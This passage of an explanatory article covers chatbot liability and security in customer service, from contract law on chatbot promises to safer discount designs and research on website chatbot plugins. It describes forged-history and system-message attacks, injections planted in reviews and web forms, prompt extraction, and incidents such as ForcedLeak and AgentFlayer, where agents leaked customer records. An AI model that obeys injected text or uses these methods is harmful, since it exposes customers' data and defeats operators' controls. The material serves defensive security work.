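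A customer would first have to show that the chatbot's words looked like an offer from the company. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), an analysis by the US law firm McDermott, uses an example from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. In it, a dog that fetches beer for its owner starts making trips without permission, and the owner still has to pay because the owner uses the dog to make purchases. A chatbot can bind a company in the same way if customers reasonably understand that the company has authorised it to make offers.

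Hinojosa reaches a similar result through *apparent authority*, which binds a business to its representative's promises if the business led customers to believe the representative could make them. A company can create that belief by giving a chatbot its branding and a customer-service role, even if it never allowed the chatbot to give discounts. She argues that companies should bear the risk because they choose and supervise the software, while customers can't tell which promises are authorised.

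That argument is much weaker for a customer who knows the promise is unauthorised. Bakke wrote the "legally binding" phrase himself and could hardly have believed that the dealer was selling a new car for $1. Common-law courts generally don't let buyers enforce a price they knew was a mistake. Business Insider's reporter said the $1 deal wasn't binding, which is probably right, although no court considered it.

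The British discount is less clear-cut. Shops often take 25% off, so a customer who asked for a discount and was offered that much might well believe the offer. An 80% discount offered after an hour of bargaining would be harder to believe, especially once the checkout had rejected the code. The chat log would probably be the shop's best evidence of what the customer knew, which is a reason to keep logs for as long as data-protection law allows.

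Terms of use may help the company, but *Moffatt* doesn't settle how much. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so Rivers never considered whether they would have protected the airline. Hinojosa thinks a standard disclaimer shouldn't be enough when a company presents its chatbot as an official service channel. A specific term, such as "no sale is final until the shop confirms the order", would probably be more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

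Even without a contract, a customer may have other claims. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* lists misrepresentation, unfair or deceptive practices and estoppel, a rule that can stop a company from going back on something a customer relied on. But someone who manipulated the chatbot into making the statement would struggle to show that they reasonably relied on it, as *Moffatt* required.

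No published ruling appears to decide whether a company must honour a promise that a customer manipulated its chatbot into making. *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, by Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, found no reported case in South Africa about misleading statements of any kind by an AI chatbot.

The closest decision comes from the Hangzhou Internet Court in China. In June 2025, a man named Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about a university, and the app invented a campus. When he challenged the answer, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong and suggested that he sue, according to City News Service. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI system has no legal standing to make a binding promise, and that the developer hadn't authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. The law firm Gowling WLG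 notes that neither side appealed.

This decision and *Moffatt* answer different questions, though their outcomes look opposed. In *Moffatt*, Rivers awarded damages for a careless statement and did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. The Hangzhou court considered whether the promise itself was binding. Its reasoning would help a company in China whose chatbot had been coaxed into a promise. However, Liang reportedly hadn't coaxed the chatbot, which was a general question-answering app and not a shop's sales channel.

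### Letting the chatbot quote offers but not create them

A shop can avoid most of these disputes by keeping prices, discounts and policies in a database or approved text that the model can relay but not change.

Suppose the shoe shop sells boots for $120 and wants to give 10% off orders above $100. In a risky design, the system prompt contains a description of the promotion and an instruction to use judgement with hesitant customers, and a tool creates a working discount code for any percentage the model enters. If a visitor gets the model to enter 80%, the checkout charges $24 for the boots. Without the tool, the model could still make up a code. The checkout would reject it, but the customer would have the promise in writing, as in the British case.

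In a safer design, the shop stores each offer with an identifier, a percentage, a condition, an expiry date and an approved sentence describing it. The process then works as follows:

1. The visitor asks for a discount, and the model calls a tool that looks up current offers. The model can't send the tool a percentage.
2. The server checks the visitor's basket against the shop's own prices and returns the identifier of any offer that applies.
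3. The model puts the identifier in its reply, and the server replaces it with the approved sentence. If the identifier isn't on the list for that basket, the server removes it.
4. The checkout applies the stored discount and charges $108.

In this design, a user can't change the price by flattering the chatbot for an hour, but the model could still write "80% off" in its reply. The shop can display approved offers in a separate box, with a notice beside it that no other offer is valid. An output filter can also check the rest of the reply for prices and percentages.

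Some commercial products work broadly like this. In Personyze's *AI Agent Platform*, the shop writes the offers and the rules for who gets them, and the assistant only matches offers to visitors. Gorgias lets a shop choose whether its assistant gives discounts and how freely. These descriptions come from the vendors and don't show how well either product resists manipulation.

The same approach works for policies. If Air Canada's chatbot and bereavement page had displayed the same approved passage, they could not have contradicted each other. Cursor's chatbot had no login policy to quote, so a system restricted to approved text would have passed the question to a person. Each stored figure also needs a clear label. BMW Toronto's sales manager said the chatbot was supposed to relay only offers made by staff, but it relayed the loan balance instead. The dealer now has employees present all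 such offers.

Using approved text doesn't stop a chatbot from writing a rude poem, and it makes the chatbot less helpful. For example, a customer might ask whether she can return sale boots that she received as a gift and wore once indoors. The approved policy may not cover that combination, and Mondaq warns that a chatbot can describe a policy correctly but apply it wrongly to a particular customer. Staff would have to handle more of these questions, and a customer whose boots arrived too late for a wedding would have to wait for a person to offer compensation.

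Fixed offers also rule out haggling, which some shops want to allow. Nibble, a British company, sells a chatbot that bargains with customers, and Fortune (2024) reports that more than 200 sellers had bought it. The Star's *You can now get discounts by haggling with AI chatbots* (2024) reports that one customer got £70 off a £940 mattress, and that Nibble apparently resists the tricks that worked on similar chatbots.

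The shoe shop could allow some bargaining by letting the model propose a price and having the server reject anything below a fixed minimum. With a minimum of $105 for the $120 boots, no visitor could save more than $15. But customers would probably tell each other how to get the lowest price, so the shop should choose a minimum it would accept for every pair.

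## How website software weakens the model's own defences

People persuaded chatbots, one message at a time, to offer a $1 Tahoe and an 80% discount. On thousands of websites, visitors could instead have forged the chatbot's earlier messages, because the software around the model accepted whatever conversation history the browser sent.

Providers train models to rank an operator's messages above a visitor's, but this can only help if the website's software labels each message correctly. In a November 2025 study of 17 chatbot plugins, Kaya and colleagues found that many didn't label messages correctly.

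### The plugins and the sites that use them

Seven of the plugins work only with WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and the other ten work on any site. To count the sites, the team searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the traces each plugin leaves in a page's code. The August 2024 archive covers 38.3 million registered domains, and 10,417 of them used one of the plugins. By April 2025 the number had risen to 17,474.

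When the team visited 200 of the sites in September 2024, only 125 chatbots answered. At that rate, about 6,500 of the 10,417 sites had a working chatbot. Another 37 chatbots in the sample appeared on the page but failed to reply, 13 of them because the site had used up its OpenAI quota.

Kaya and colleagues did not test products from larger suppliers such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they consider generally less prone to these flaws. The results therefore apply better to a small shop's chatbot than to a bank's.

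### Forging the conversation

Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 of the August 2024 sites, leave the conversation history in the visitor's browser, which sends some or all of it back with every question. None checked that the returned version matched the real conversation.

Suppose the shoe shop uses one of these plugins, and a visitor asks for a Python script. The chatbot declines. The visitor's next request includes that refusal, but the visitor can edit the request to replace the refusal with an agreement to help. They can also insert a message with the system label, which only the shop should be able to use. The model then reads the shop's real system prompt along with forged instructions that also seem to come from the shop. Seven of the eight plugins accepted both kinds of forgery, and the eighth accepted only forged chatbot replies.

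In experiments by Lei and colleagues, one off-topic answer led to another. Forged replies probably work for the same reason, but a visitor who controls the chat history can invent the first answer.

Forged system messages get around the provider's training. Providers train the model on many examples in which a user tries to override the system message and the model declines. A forgery changes the message's label from user to system, so these examples don't cover it.

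None of the eight plugins showed these forgeries in the site owner's dashboard. They displayed the chatbot's original greeting even if the visitor had replaced it, and they left out system messages. If a shop used its chat log in a dispute over a discount, the log could show the chatbot making an offer for no apparent reason. With three of the plugins, the owner could still find the full request in the model provider's log.

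To test forgery on live sites, the team randomly picked 300 that used the most popular plugin, which the paper doesn't name. They tried to extract each chatbot's system prompt in three ways. Simply asking for it worked on 1% of the sites. Adding a forged chatbot message raised the success rate to 55%, and a forged system message raised it to 56%. Overall, 219 chatbots (73%) disclosed their prompts.

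The team could not see the real prompts, so they counted an extraction as successful when the reply contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot. A model could have made some of these up, but most of the extracted text closely matched templates that the plugin's maker supplies, which would be unlikely if the models had invented it.

The jump from 1% to 56% also overstates the effect of the label, because the forged messages gave the model a pretext for disclosing its prompt and the plain request didn't. Isolating the label's effect requires sending the same text under different labels.

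### The same attack under three labels

Kaya and colleagues did this with a simulated sales chatbot for a company that makes water bottles. They ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, released between 2024 and mid-2025, and tried to make it do three things:

- recite its system prompt,
- write a short Python program, and
- post the attacker's link to the whole company with the staff-notification tool described earlier.

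The researchers delivered each attack as a forged system message, as a forged chatbot message, or within the visitor's own message. They also varied the system prompt. The basic version described the sales job but set no strict limits. The hardened version told the model not to do anything unrelated to that job, and a third version also banned coding by name. They ran each combination ten times per model.

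The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged chatbot message | Visitor's own message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recite the system prompt | Basic | 54 | 41 | 28 |
| | Hardened | 60 | 38 | 0 |
| | Hardened, coding banned | 60 | 42 | 1 |
| Write code | Basic | 98 | 59 | 10 |
| | Hardened | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| | Hardened, coding banned | 24 | 15 | 0 |
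| Misuse the tool | Basic | 30 | 48 | 37 |
| | Hardened | 40 | 67 | 38 |
| | Hardened, coding banned | 60 | 71 | 37 |

The forged-system column covers only the five OpenAI models, because the others don't accept extra system messages partway through a conversation. The other two columns cover all 11 models. On the OpenAI models with the basic prompt, changing only the label on the coding attack changed how often it worked. It succeeded 98% of the time as a system message, 52% as a chatbot message and never as the visitor's own message.

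With the ban on coding in place, no visitor got code by asking in their own role, but the general hardened prompt had already stopped these requests. (The paper's text gives their success rate with the basic prompt as about 20%, but its table gives 10%, nearly all from Gemini 2.0 Flash.) The explicit ban on coding cut the success rate of forged messages by more than half, but about a quarter of forged system messages still got the code.

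A visitor might still be able to get code from these models, even though all 110 attempts failed. The team used only one wording for each attack, and Lei and colleagues got code out of stronger models by disguising the request.

Hardening the prompt made no difference to typed attacks on the tool, which succeeded about 37% of the time with all three versions of the prompt. The three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku misused the tool every time, while the other seven models almost never did.

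Typing into the chat window is an inadequate test, because a tool can pass it and still be vulnerable to forged messages. With Claude Sonnet 4, all 30 attempts to misuse the tool through the visitor's own message failed, but all 30 that used a forged chatbot message succeeded.

Kaya and colleagues conclude that instructions about the chatbot's role and instructions about its tools protect largely separate things. That would explain why hardening the prompt didn't help, but not why forged messages succeeded more often with the stricter prompts.

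Larger models weren't reliably more resistant either. OpenAI's small models generally resisted manipulation better than its large ones, while Anthropic's small model did worse than its larger ones. Anthropic's models did better against prompt extraction and off-topic work, and OpenAI's did better against tool misuse.

These rates are for older models, and those released since mid-2025 may resist typed attacks better. But newer models still rely on the software's labels and can't check whether a system message really came from the shop. More complex attacks could also succeed more often, because the team chose simple ones. They wrote five versions of each attack and kept the one that worked best in trials on some of the models.

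### Customer reviews with the shop's authority

A visitor who forges a conversation affects only their own chat, but a planted review can affect every customer who asks about that product until someone removes it.

Fifteen of the plugins can collect a site's text automatically, and in local tests all 15 collected text written by strangers along with the site's own. On live sites, customer reviews had already reached the chatbots of 13 of the 100 shops the team checked. Strangers' text can also come from guest articles, support threads or social media posts that a site displays.

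This text would be easier to separate from the shop's own if the plugins labelled it correctly. The tool role, which has the least authority, is the natural label for retrieved text, but only one of the 15 plugins used it. Three inserted the text as a message from the visitor, four as a message from the chatbot and seven as a system message. Those seven give a stranger's product review the same authority as the shop's own instructions.

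The team could read these labels directly for the WordPress plugins. For most of the others, they inferred the labels by configuring a chatbot to report how it had received a passage and taking the majority answer from five attempts, so a few labels could be wrong.

They then measured the effect in the simulated shop. They planted a review telling the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand of water bottle, and had an innocent customer ask about the product. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot ran the search and put the resulting links in its answer. With the basic system prompt, the success rate depended on where the software put the retrieved text:

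| Where the retrieved text went | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| Added to the end of the system prompt | 41 |
| Separate system message (OpenAI models only) | 38 |
| Visitor message | 31 |
| Chatbot message | 15 |
| Tool message | 13 |

For some models the difference was much larger. Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed the instruction planted in the review nine times in ten when the text was part of the system prompt, and once in ten when it had the tool label. Three smaller models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, never obeyed it in the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following system prompt instructions, including planted ones.

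Some plugins put tags around retrieved text to mark where it begins and ends. The tags cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38% to 8% when the text was in a separate system message, but only from 41% to 39% when it was part of the system prompt.

With the tool label and a hardened prompt but no tags, 6% of attacks still succeeded. For a popular product, that could mean several misled customers a day. The owner might not find out why, because only two of the plugins have dashboards that show which passages the chatbot retrieved.

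### What the plugin makers fixed

In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues reported the forged-history flaw to the makers of all eight affected plugins, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved conversation histories to its own server and issued stricter prompt templates that explicitly ban coding.

The second most popular plugin still accepts forged messages but now logs a warning when it detects one. Its maker said some customers' workflows depend on modifying messages, and called fixing the problem "a delicate balance". When the paper came out, the other plugins' makers had taken no effective action on this flaw.

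The fix to the leading plugin covered about 7,600 of the sites in the April 2025 count. The seven unfixed plugins ran on about 5,700. One company's decision therefore protected more than half of the affected sites, probably without their owners having to do anything.

The team also warned the two leading makers about scraped reviews, and neither had acted. This flaw is harder to fix because a shop may want its chatbot to know what customers think of a product. Changing the reviews' label to "tool" would let the chatbot keep using them and reduce the risk, and a maker could do it in an update.

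Kaya and colleagues built two prototype defences that plugin makers could add cheaply. One of them, UGCBuster, finds the parts of a page that contain visitors' text, so that the plugin can leave them out. It groups a page's text by its position in the page's code, then asks a language model to look for signs of customer contributions, such as usernames, dates and replies. In a manual check of three pages on each of ten shopping sites, it found the right sections and wrongly flagged only one other section. It cost about 5 cents a page. The check shows that UGCBuster can recognise ordinary reviews, but it doesn't show whether the tool would catch one written to avoid detection.

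The other prototype uses a language model to rewrite the instructions for each tool. For the notification tool, it added a rule to use only the channel and topics that the owner had set. Successful attacks fell by 40–75%. If that is a relative reduction, the worst rate in the experiment, 71%, would fall to between 18% and 43%. That is still far too high for a tool that can do harm, particularly when the visitor can keep trying.

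The paper's reviewers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy cautioned that neither defence had been tested against an attacker who adapts to it. Both defences also depend on a model's judgement, whereas a plugin that refuses forged histories does not.

### Eurostar's partly checked history

A plugin that leaves the history in the browser can still detect changes by signing each message. The server uses a secret key to compute a code from the message and sends the two together. If the visitor alters the message, the code no longer matches, and the visitor can't compute a new one without the key. Kaya and colleagues recommend this for plugins that don't store histories on a server.

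The cross-Channel train operator Eurostar used signatures of this kind in its chatbot, but its server didn't check them all. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners discovered the flaw in 2025 while using the company's website. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes his account at length.

The chat window sent the whole conversation with each question. A filter examined the newest message, and the server signed it if it passed. The server verified only the newest signature, so Donald could rewrite the earlier messages and send them to the model unchecked, as long as his newest message was harmless. He obtained the model's name and the system prompt this way.

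The designers may have assumed that every earlier message had passed the filter when it was new, which is only certain if the browser returns the messages unchanged. Checking each message's signature separately would still let a visitor delete or reorder genuine messages, so the signature needs to cover the whole conversation in order.

Donald also got the chatbot to return code that ran in his own chat window, and found that the server accepted made-up conversation IDs. He did not try to access other people's chats.

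Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot "did not have access to other systems" and that no sensitive customer data was at risk (*Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*). The company had an interest in saying so, but Donald's findings are consistent with its statement. He wrote that the prompt injection had not exposed other users' data, and that the bigger risk would come if Eurostar connected the chatbot to personal or account details.

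It is less clear whether Eurostar fixed the flaws completely. Pen Test Partners published them on 22 December 2025, and Willing writes that it confirmed the fixes first. But in SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025), Donald says he still doesn't know whether Eurostar fully fixed every issue. He had first reported the flaws on 11 June. Before they were published, Eurostar overlooked his original email, and one of its security executives suggested that his persistence could look like blackmail.

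The developer mldangelo, who works on the open-source red-teaming tool Promptfoo, argues in *Eurostar chatbot analysis* that most of Donald's findings weren't vulnerabilities. On this view, a vulnerability has to cross a security boundary and cause demonstrable harm, such as revealing another customer's booking. Getting past the filter on a help chatbot with no tools or private data only lets visitors see different text in their own window. The one clear bug, mldangelo argues, was that the chat window ran code from the chatbot's replies, and its severity was low because Donald could only run the code in his own window.

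The two sides agree about what happened, and the developer's description of the harm is fair for the chatbot that Eurostar had in 2025. Whether the history check is a serious flaw depends on what tools companies later add to their chatbots. The most popular plugin in the study by Kaya and colleagues introduced tools in February 2025. By April, 144 chatbots were using them, including 42 with tools defined by the site's own developers. An operator that adds an order look-up to a working chatbot may not test how the server handles the conversation history.

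### What a leaked system prompt is worth

The attackers obtained a system prompt in both the field test and the Eurostar case. In the field test, 31% of the prompts that Kaya and colleagues extracted were exact copies of templates that anyone could already read in the plugin maker's documentation or dashboard. mldangelo points out that Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts for their own consumer chatbots.

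A leaked system prompt is more useful to an attacker when it contains details specific to the operator. It may show which subjects the operator tried to block and how, so the attacker has less to guess. More importantly, the most popular plugin puts its tool instructions in the system prompt, so a leak can reveal what the chatbot can do and what information each tool expects. In the shoe shop's case, an attacker might learn that the order look-up needs only an order number.

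An extracted prompt can also embarrass the operator. About 5% of the prompts the team extracted told the chatbot to collect visitors' names, contact details or other personal information. The model provider receives these details and the plugin's vendor can see them, which may break data-protection law. Some operators also pay for professionally written prompts, which a competitor could copy.

The prompt is hard to keep secret because injection is only one way to get it. Four of the 17 plugins exposed it as plain text, so a visitor could read it without tricking the model. The most popular plugin listed its active tools in the code of the chat window, and its network traffic showed what each tool received and returned. The team used this to count tools without sending the chatbots any messages.

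Some software exposed access keys or uploaded documents as well as prompts. One plugin, in use on more than 130 sites, contacted OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser and included the site owner's access key in plain text. Anyone who copied the key could run up charges on the owner's account without using the chatbot. According to an earlier poster by the same project, from the ACTION AI Institute, three plugins on more than 250 university websites exposed documents that administrators had uploaded, some of which may have contained non-public information such as email addresses.

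An instruction to keep the prompt confidential is still worth including, because it is easy to add and stops some casual requests. In the simulated shop, hardened prompts cut the success rate of extraction attempts made through the visitor's own message from 28% to 1% or less. But the same prompts failed in 38–60% of attempts with forged messages, and the operator may not know that its software allows forgery, so it is safer to assume that someone will eventually read the prompt.

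Passwords, access keys and personal data therefore don't belong in the prompt, and neither do rules that stop working once customers know about them. Suppose the shoe shop normally accepts returns for 30 days but allows 60 if a customer says the boots caused an injury. If that rule is in the prompt, anyone who extracts it can falsely claim an injury to get the extra 30 days. The shop could instead keep the rule on its server, have staff confirm the injury, and give the model only the final return date for that order.

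## Chatbots that can look up more records than the visitor may see

Keeping the returns rule on the server hides it from anyone who extracts the system prompt. But the chatbot still has to look up an order to find its return date, and the shoe shop has to make sure the order belongs to the person asking.

### How an order look-up becomes a confused deputy

Suppose a customer whose own order is number 48213 asks the chatbot about order 48212, which belongs to a stranger.

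1. When the shop installed the chatbot, it created an account for it in the order database. The chatbot serves every customer, so the account can read every order.
2. The model reads the question and writes a look-up request for order 48212.
3. The server runs the request under the chatbot's account.
4. The database checks whether that account may read order 48212. It may, so the database returns the stranger's name, address and purchases.
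5. The model puts those details in its reply.

The database checked the chatbot's permissions instead of the visitor's, which makes the chatbot a confused deputy. The "My orders" page on the same website doesn't have this problem, because it identifies the customer from the login and fetches only that customer's orders. The chatbot's tool instead uses an order number that the visitor gave the model.

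The shop could tell the model to discuss only the customer's own orders. But the model would then have to work out which orders those are, often only from what the visitor typed, and the visitor may have typed someone else's name.

Chatbots often get such broad accounts because the software offers no narrower option. According to *AC4A* (2026), which proposes finer permissions, current systems give an AI agent either full access to a service or none. Someone who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar has to let it read and change every other event.

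*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), from the security company Tenable, describes a test that closely resembles the shoe shop's situation. Tenable used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents without programming, to make a travel-booking agent with invented customers and card numbers. The agent had restrictive instructions and a look-up tool that fetched one reservation at a time, which was meant to stop customers from seeing more than one. When the testers asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran the tool three times and returned the card details for all three.

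The one-record limit restricted how many records each call returned, but not whose. Tenable's post attributes the leak to prompt injection in its title, but calls the request "just a straightforward prompt" in the text. The agent could also edit too much of a booking, including the price, so the testers could change a $1,000 charge to $0.

Consecutive order numbers make other people's records easy to find. If the shoe shop had 100,000 orders and gave each a random ten-digit number, a guess would match an order only once in 100,000 tries on average. But random numbers wouldn't stop someone who read the number off a discarded parcel label, and they don't help if the tool can also search by name.

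A search by name can expose records even when nobody intends it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) used tau-bench, a test of AI agents serving simulated customers of an online shop. No two customers in the original test had the same name and zip code, so it could not reveal mix-ups. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks and ran them with 13 agents, producing 1,131 conversations for each combination of look-up version and customer order.

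When another customer with the same name and zip code came first in the database, agents disclosed that customer's details and made changes to the wrong account, even though the person asking had given their own name and zip code correctly. When agents also checked the street address, they completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer matched.

### A hundred rows for an ordinary request

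With some chatbots, the visitor doesn't need a name or a number. Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) describes a development version of a chatbot that the security firm found during a routine scan of a client's internet-facing systems. Opening the page logged the tester in as an administrator.

The tester spent an hour on prompt injection, and the chatbot resisted every attempt. It also refused to run commands on the server. But it explained that it turned each question into a database query and passed it to other agents to run. It showed the tester those queries and listed the tables the agents could read.

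The tester then asked for everything in one of the customer tables. The chatbot replied that the table was too large to display and offered the first 100 rows instead. The tester accepted and received real, highly sensitive customer data. The client took the chatbot offline the same day.

Every attempt to break the chatbot's rules had failed, but a request that the rules allowed returned the data. A filter trained to recognise prompt injection would probably not have blocked that request. Black Lantern reported the flaw under OWASP's category of excessive agency.

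The only evidence is Black Lantern's account of an unnamed client, and Black Lantern sells the scanning service that found the flaw. The chatbot was unfinished, and a finished product would probably not log every visitor in as an administrator. But the client had connected it to real customer records, and anyone who found the page could have asked the same question.

The queries a tool accepts affect how quickly data can leak. If the shoe shop's tool fetches one order per call, a thief needs thousands of calls to copy every order, which gives the shop time to notice. If the model can write its own database queries, a single question about everyone who bought boots last month could return hundreds of customers' records.

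### Zenity's copy of a customer-service agent

Microsoft published a video of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, built a simplified replica and attacked it. The replica answered emails from anyone without human approval. It had a file listing the staff responsible for each customer account and a tool for fetching records from Salesforce, a widely used customer database.

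Zenity's attack had three stages, each carried out by email:

- The agent disclosed the names of its files and tools.
- It sent back the full contents of the staff file, which had about ten rows in the replica.
- It used the Salesforce tool to fetch customer records and emailed them to the attacker.

The last reply contained dozens of complete records, as many as would fit in one email. Zenity describes this as extracting the "entire CRM" (the customer database). A single email doesn't demonstrate that, although an attacker could presumably have asked for the rest. No real customers were affected, because the replica was connected to a Salesforce test environment (Mitchell, 2025, *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*).

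Unlike Black Lantern's tester, Zenity needed prompt injection, because the agent's job was to forward customers' requests to the right employee, not to email out records. The agent used Salesforce only to fill in details missing from those requests. A tool that fetched only the sender's own record would have been enough for most of those lookups, and the same injection would have exposed far less data.

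Zenity also searched the internet for other Copilot Studio agents and found more than 3,500, according to *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter post by one of Zenity's founders. Mitchell reports that Zenity considers them all "wide open" to similar attacks. The post gives only the number of agents found, which is weak evidence of how many could be manipulated or had access to customer records.

Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000. The emails Zenity used no longer work. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggest Microsoft mainly added a filter that recognises injected instructions. Zenity expects other wordings to get past it.

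Zenity benefits from that warning, but the warning is consistent with David C's view that prompt injection may never be fully fixable. A filter also leaves the agent's access to records unchanged. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) is more independent. It expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports but calls this one "sobering reading".

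Zenity advises companies to list the exact email addresses that can trigger an agent. This works for an agent that serves staff or a few business partners, but a shop's support address has to accept email from strangers.

### Agents that visitors never talk to

A stranger can also reach customer records through an agent that only employees use. The method is similar to planting a review, except that the stranger submits the text through a contact form or a support ticket.

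Salesforce lets businesses put an enquiry form on their websites and saves each entry as a sales lead. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees as an example of who fills it in. Many of these businesses process the leads with Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. In 2025, the security company Noma found a flaw in this arrangement and named it ForcedLeak.

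An attacker could put instructions in the form, and the agent would follow them when it later read the lead. The agent could then collect other customers' details and send them to an outside web address. Salesforce kept a list of approved addresses, but one domain on the list had expired, so an attacker could have registered it.

The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 for the flaw. According to Nudge Security, Noma reported it on 28 July, and on 8 September Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents and secured the expired domain. Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

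The patches block one route for sending data out, but an agent can still read the same records and follow instructions in a form, so another route would expose the same records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes what attackers could have stolen but doesn't report a known theft. In April 2026, the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* recorded new data-leak flaws in Agentforce and Copilot Studio, which both companies patched.

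ServiceNow sells software for handling support tickets, and by default its AI agents run with the permissions of whoever starts the task rather than through a broad account of their own. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, showed that this setup can still expose records.

Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. The user filed a ticket containing an instruction to copy in the text of someone else's ticket. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. The agent read the instruction and called on a second agent that could edit records. The second agent had the administrator's permissions, so it could read the restricted ticket and copy its contents into the user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

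In other tests, Costello got agents to email out data and to give a user administrator rights.

Limiting an agent to the logged-in person's permissions works only if that person wrote the text the agent reads. If a shoe shop limits its chatbot to the logged-in customer's orders, that customer can't use it to read anyone else's. But if an employee asks an agent to summarise the day's complaints, the agent has the employee's access while it reads text from hundreds of customers, any of whom could try to misuse that access by putting instructions in a complaint.

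ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were working as intended. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. Costello agrees that the behavior "isn't a bug in the AI" (The Hacker News, 2025), but he thinks customers should have to turn the feature on themselves. He recommends that companies separate agents that can edit records or send email from those that read tickets. He also recommends that a person approve any such edit or email, though this removes some of the automation that customers are paying for.

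ServiceNow responded differently to another of Costello's findings, a flaw that let an outsider impersonate any user by supplying that person's email address. AppOmni reported it on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it. ServiceNow took responsibility for the coding error but left customers to manage the risky default, so an operator can't assume that a fully patched product is safely configured.

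### Whether models keep records confidential on their own

If the software doesn't enforce permissions, only the model's judgement protects the records. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested that judgement at Salesforce's research division. They filled two Salesforce databases with invented records, 29,101 for a company that sells to businesses and 54,569 for one that sells to consumers, and let the agents search them freely.

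For each company, the team wrote 80 requests of each of three kinds:

- other customers' private information, such as phone numbers and order details,
- internal figures, such as results from sales analyses, and
- confidential company knowledge, such as unpublished pricing strategies.

The right response to all 240 requests was to refuse. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal or otherwise indicated that the information was confidential.

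The team published results for the company that sells to businesses. With the standard system prompt, none of the nine models refused more than 2.1% of single requests (5 of 240). In conversations with a simulated user, the highest refusal rate was 2.9%. The team then added guidelines telling the agents to decline requests for sensitive information. The table shows the results with those guidelines, along with the average score on two ordinary customer-service tasks before and after the change, all as percentages.

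| Model | Refused, single request | Refused, conversation | Task score in conversation, standard prompt | Task score in conversation, with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62.9 | 47.9 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.5 | 28.8 | 20.1 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 26.7 | 20.2 | 16.4 |
| o1 | 24.2 | 17.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 | 21.3 | 26.5 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2 | 23.8 | 26.1 | 15.1 |
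| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 11.7 | 7.9 | 23.2 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 16.3 | 15.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.7 | 1.7 | 22.0 | 28.1 |

The guidelines helped every model, but even the best one failed to refuse more than a third of the single requests. Seven of the nine models refused less often in conversation, which is how people use a chatbot. Huang and colleagues suggest that models attend less to the guidelines as they focus on the conversation and the task.

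The paper also describes a clear trade-off between confidentiality and completing tasks, which the results only partly support. On single requests, the average task score barely changed, from 15.5% to 14.7%. In conversation, it fell from 20.1% to 17.6%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash alone accounts for about half of that fall, and Llama 4 Maverick's score rose.

Some of the agents that didn't refuse probably searched for the confidential data and didn't find it, so they leaked nothing. Even the best agent in the study completed only 58% of ordinary tasks. The standard prompt also contained no guidelines on sensitive information, so the near-zero rates show how these models behave when an operator doesn't mention confidentiality.

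The OpenAI models and the two Llama 3.1 models date from 2024, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Current models probably follow such guidelines better, but even a low failure rate matters on a public chatbot because visitors can keep trying.

Researchers have since designed tests that check whether an agent helps authorised people as well as whether it refuses others. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent receives a list of the people who may see a restricted item and must refuse everyone else. One score falls when the agent reveals the item or grants access to the wrong person, and another measures how often authorised people get what they ask for. An agent could get a perfect first score by refusing everybody, but its second score would then be zero.

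Even when the customer is entitled to a record, parts of it may be confidential. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a case in which a customer asks for a refund and passes the identity check. The customer's record contains an internal risk rating, a watchlist flag and staff notes about past refunds. In its written reasoning, the agent decides to refuse the refund without revealing any of this. That is the right decision, but the look-up had already given the model the confidential fields, so only the model's decision kept them from the customer.

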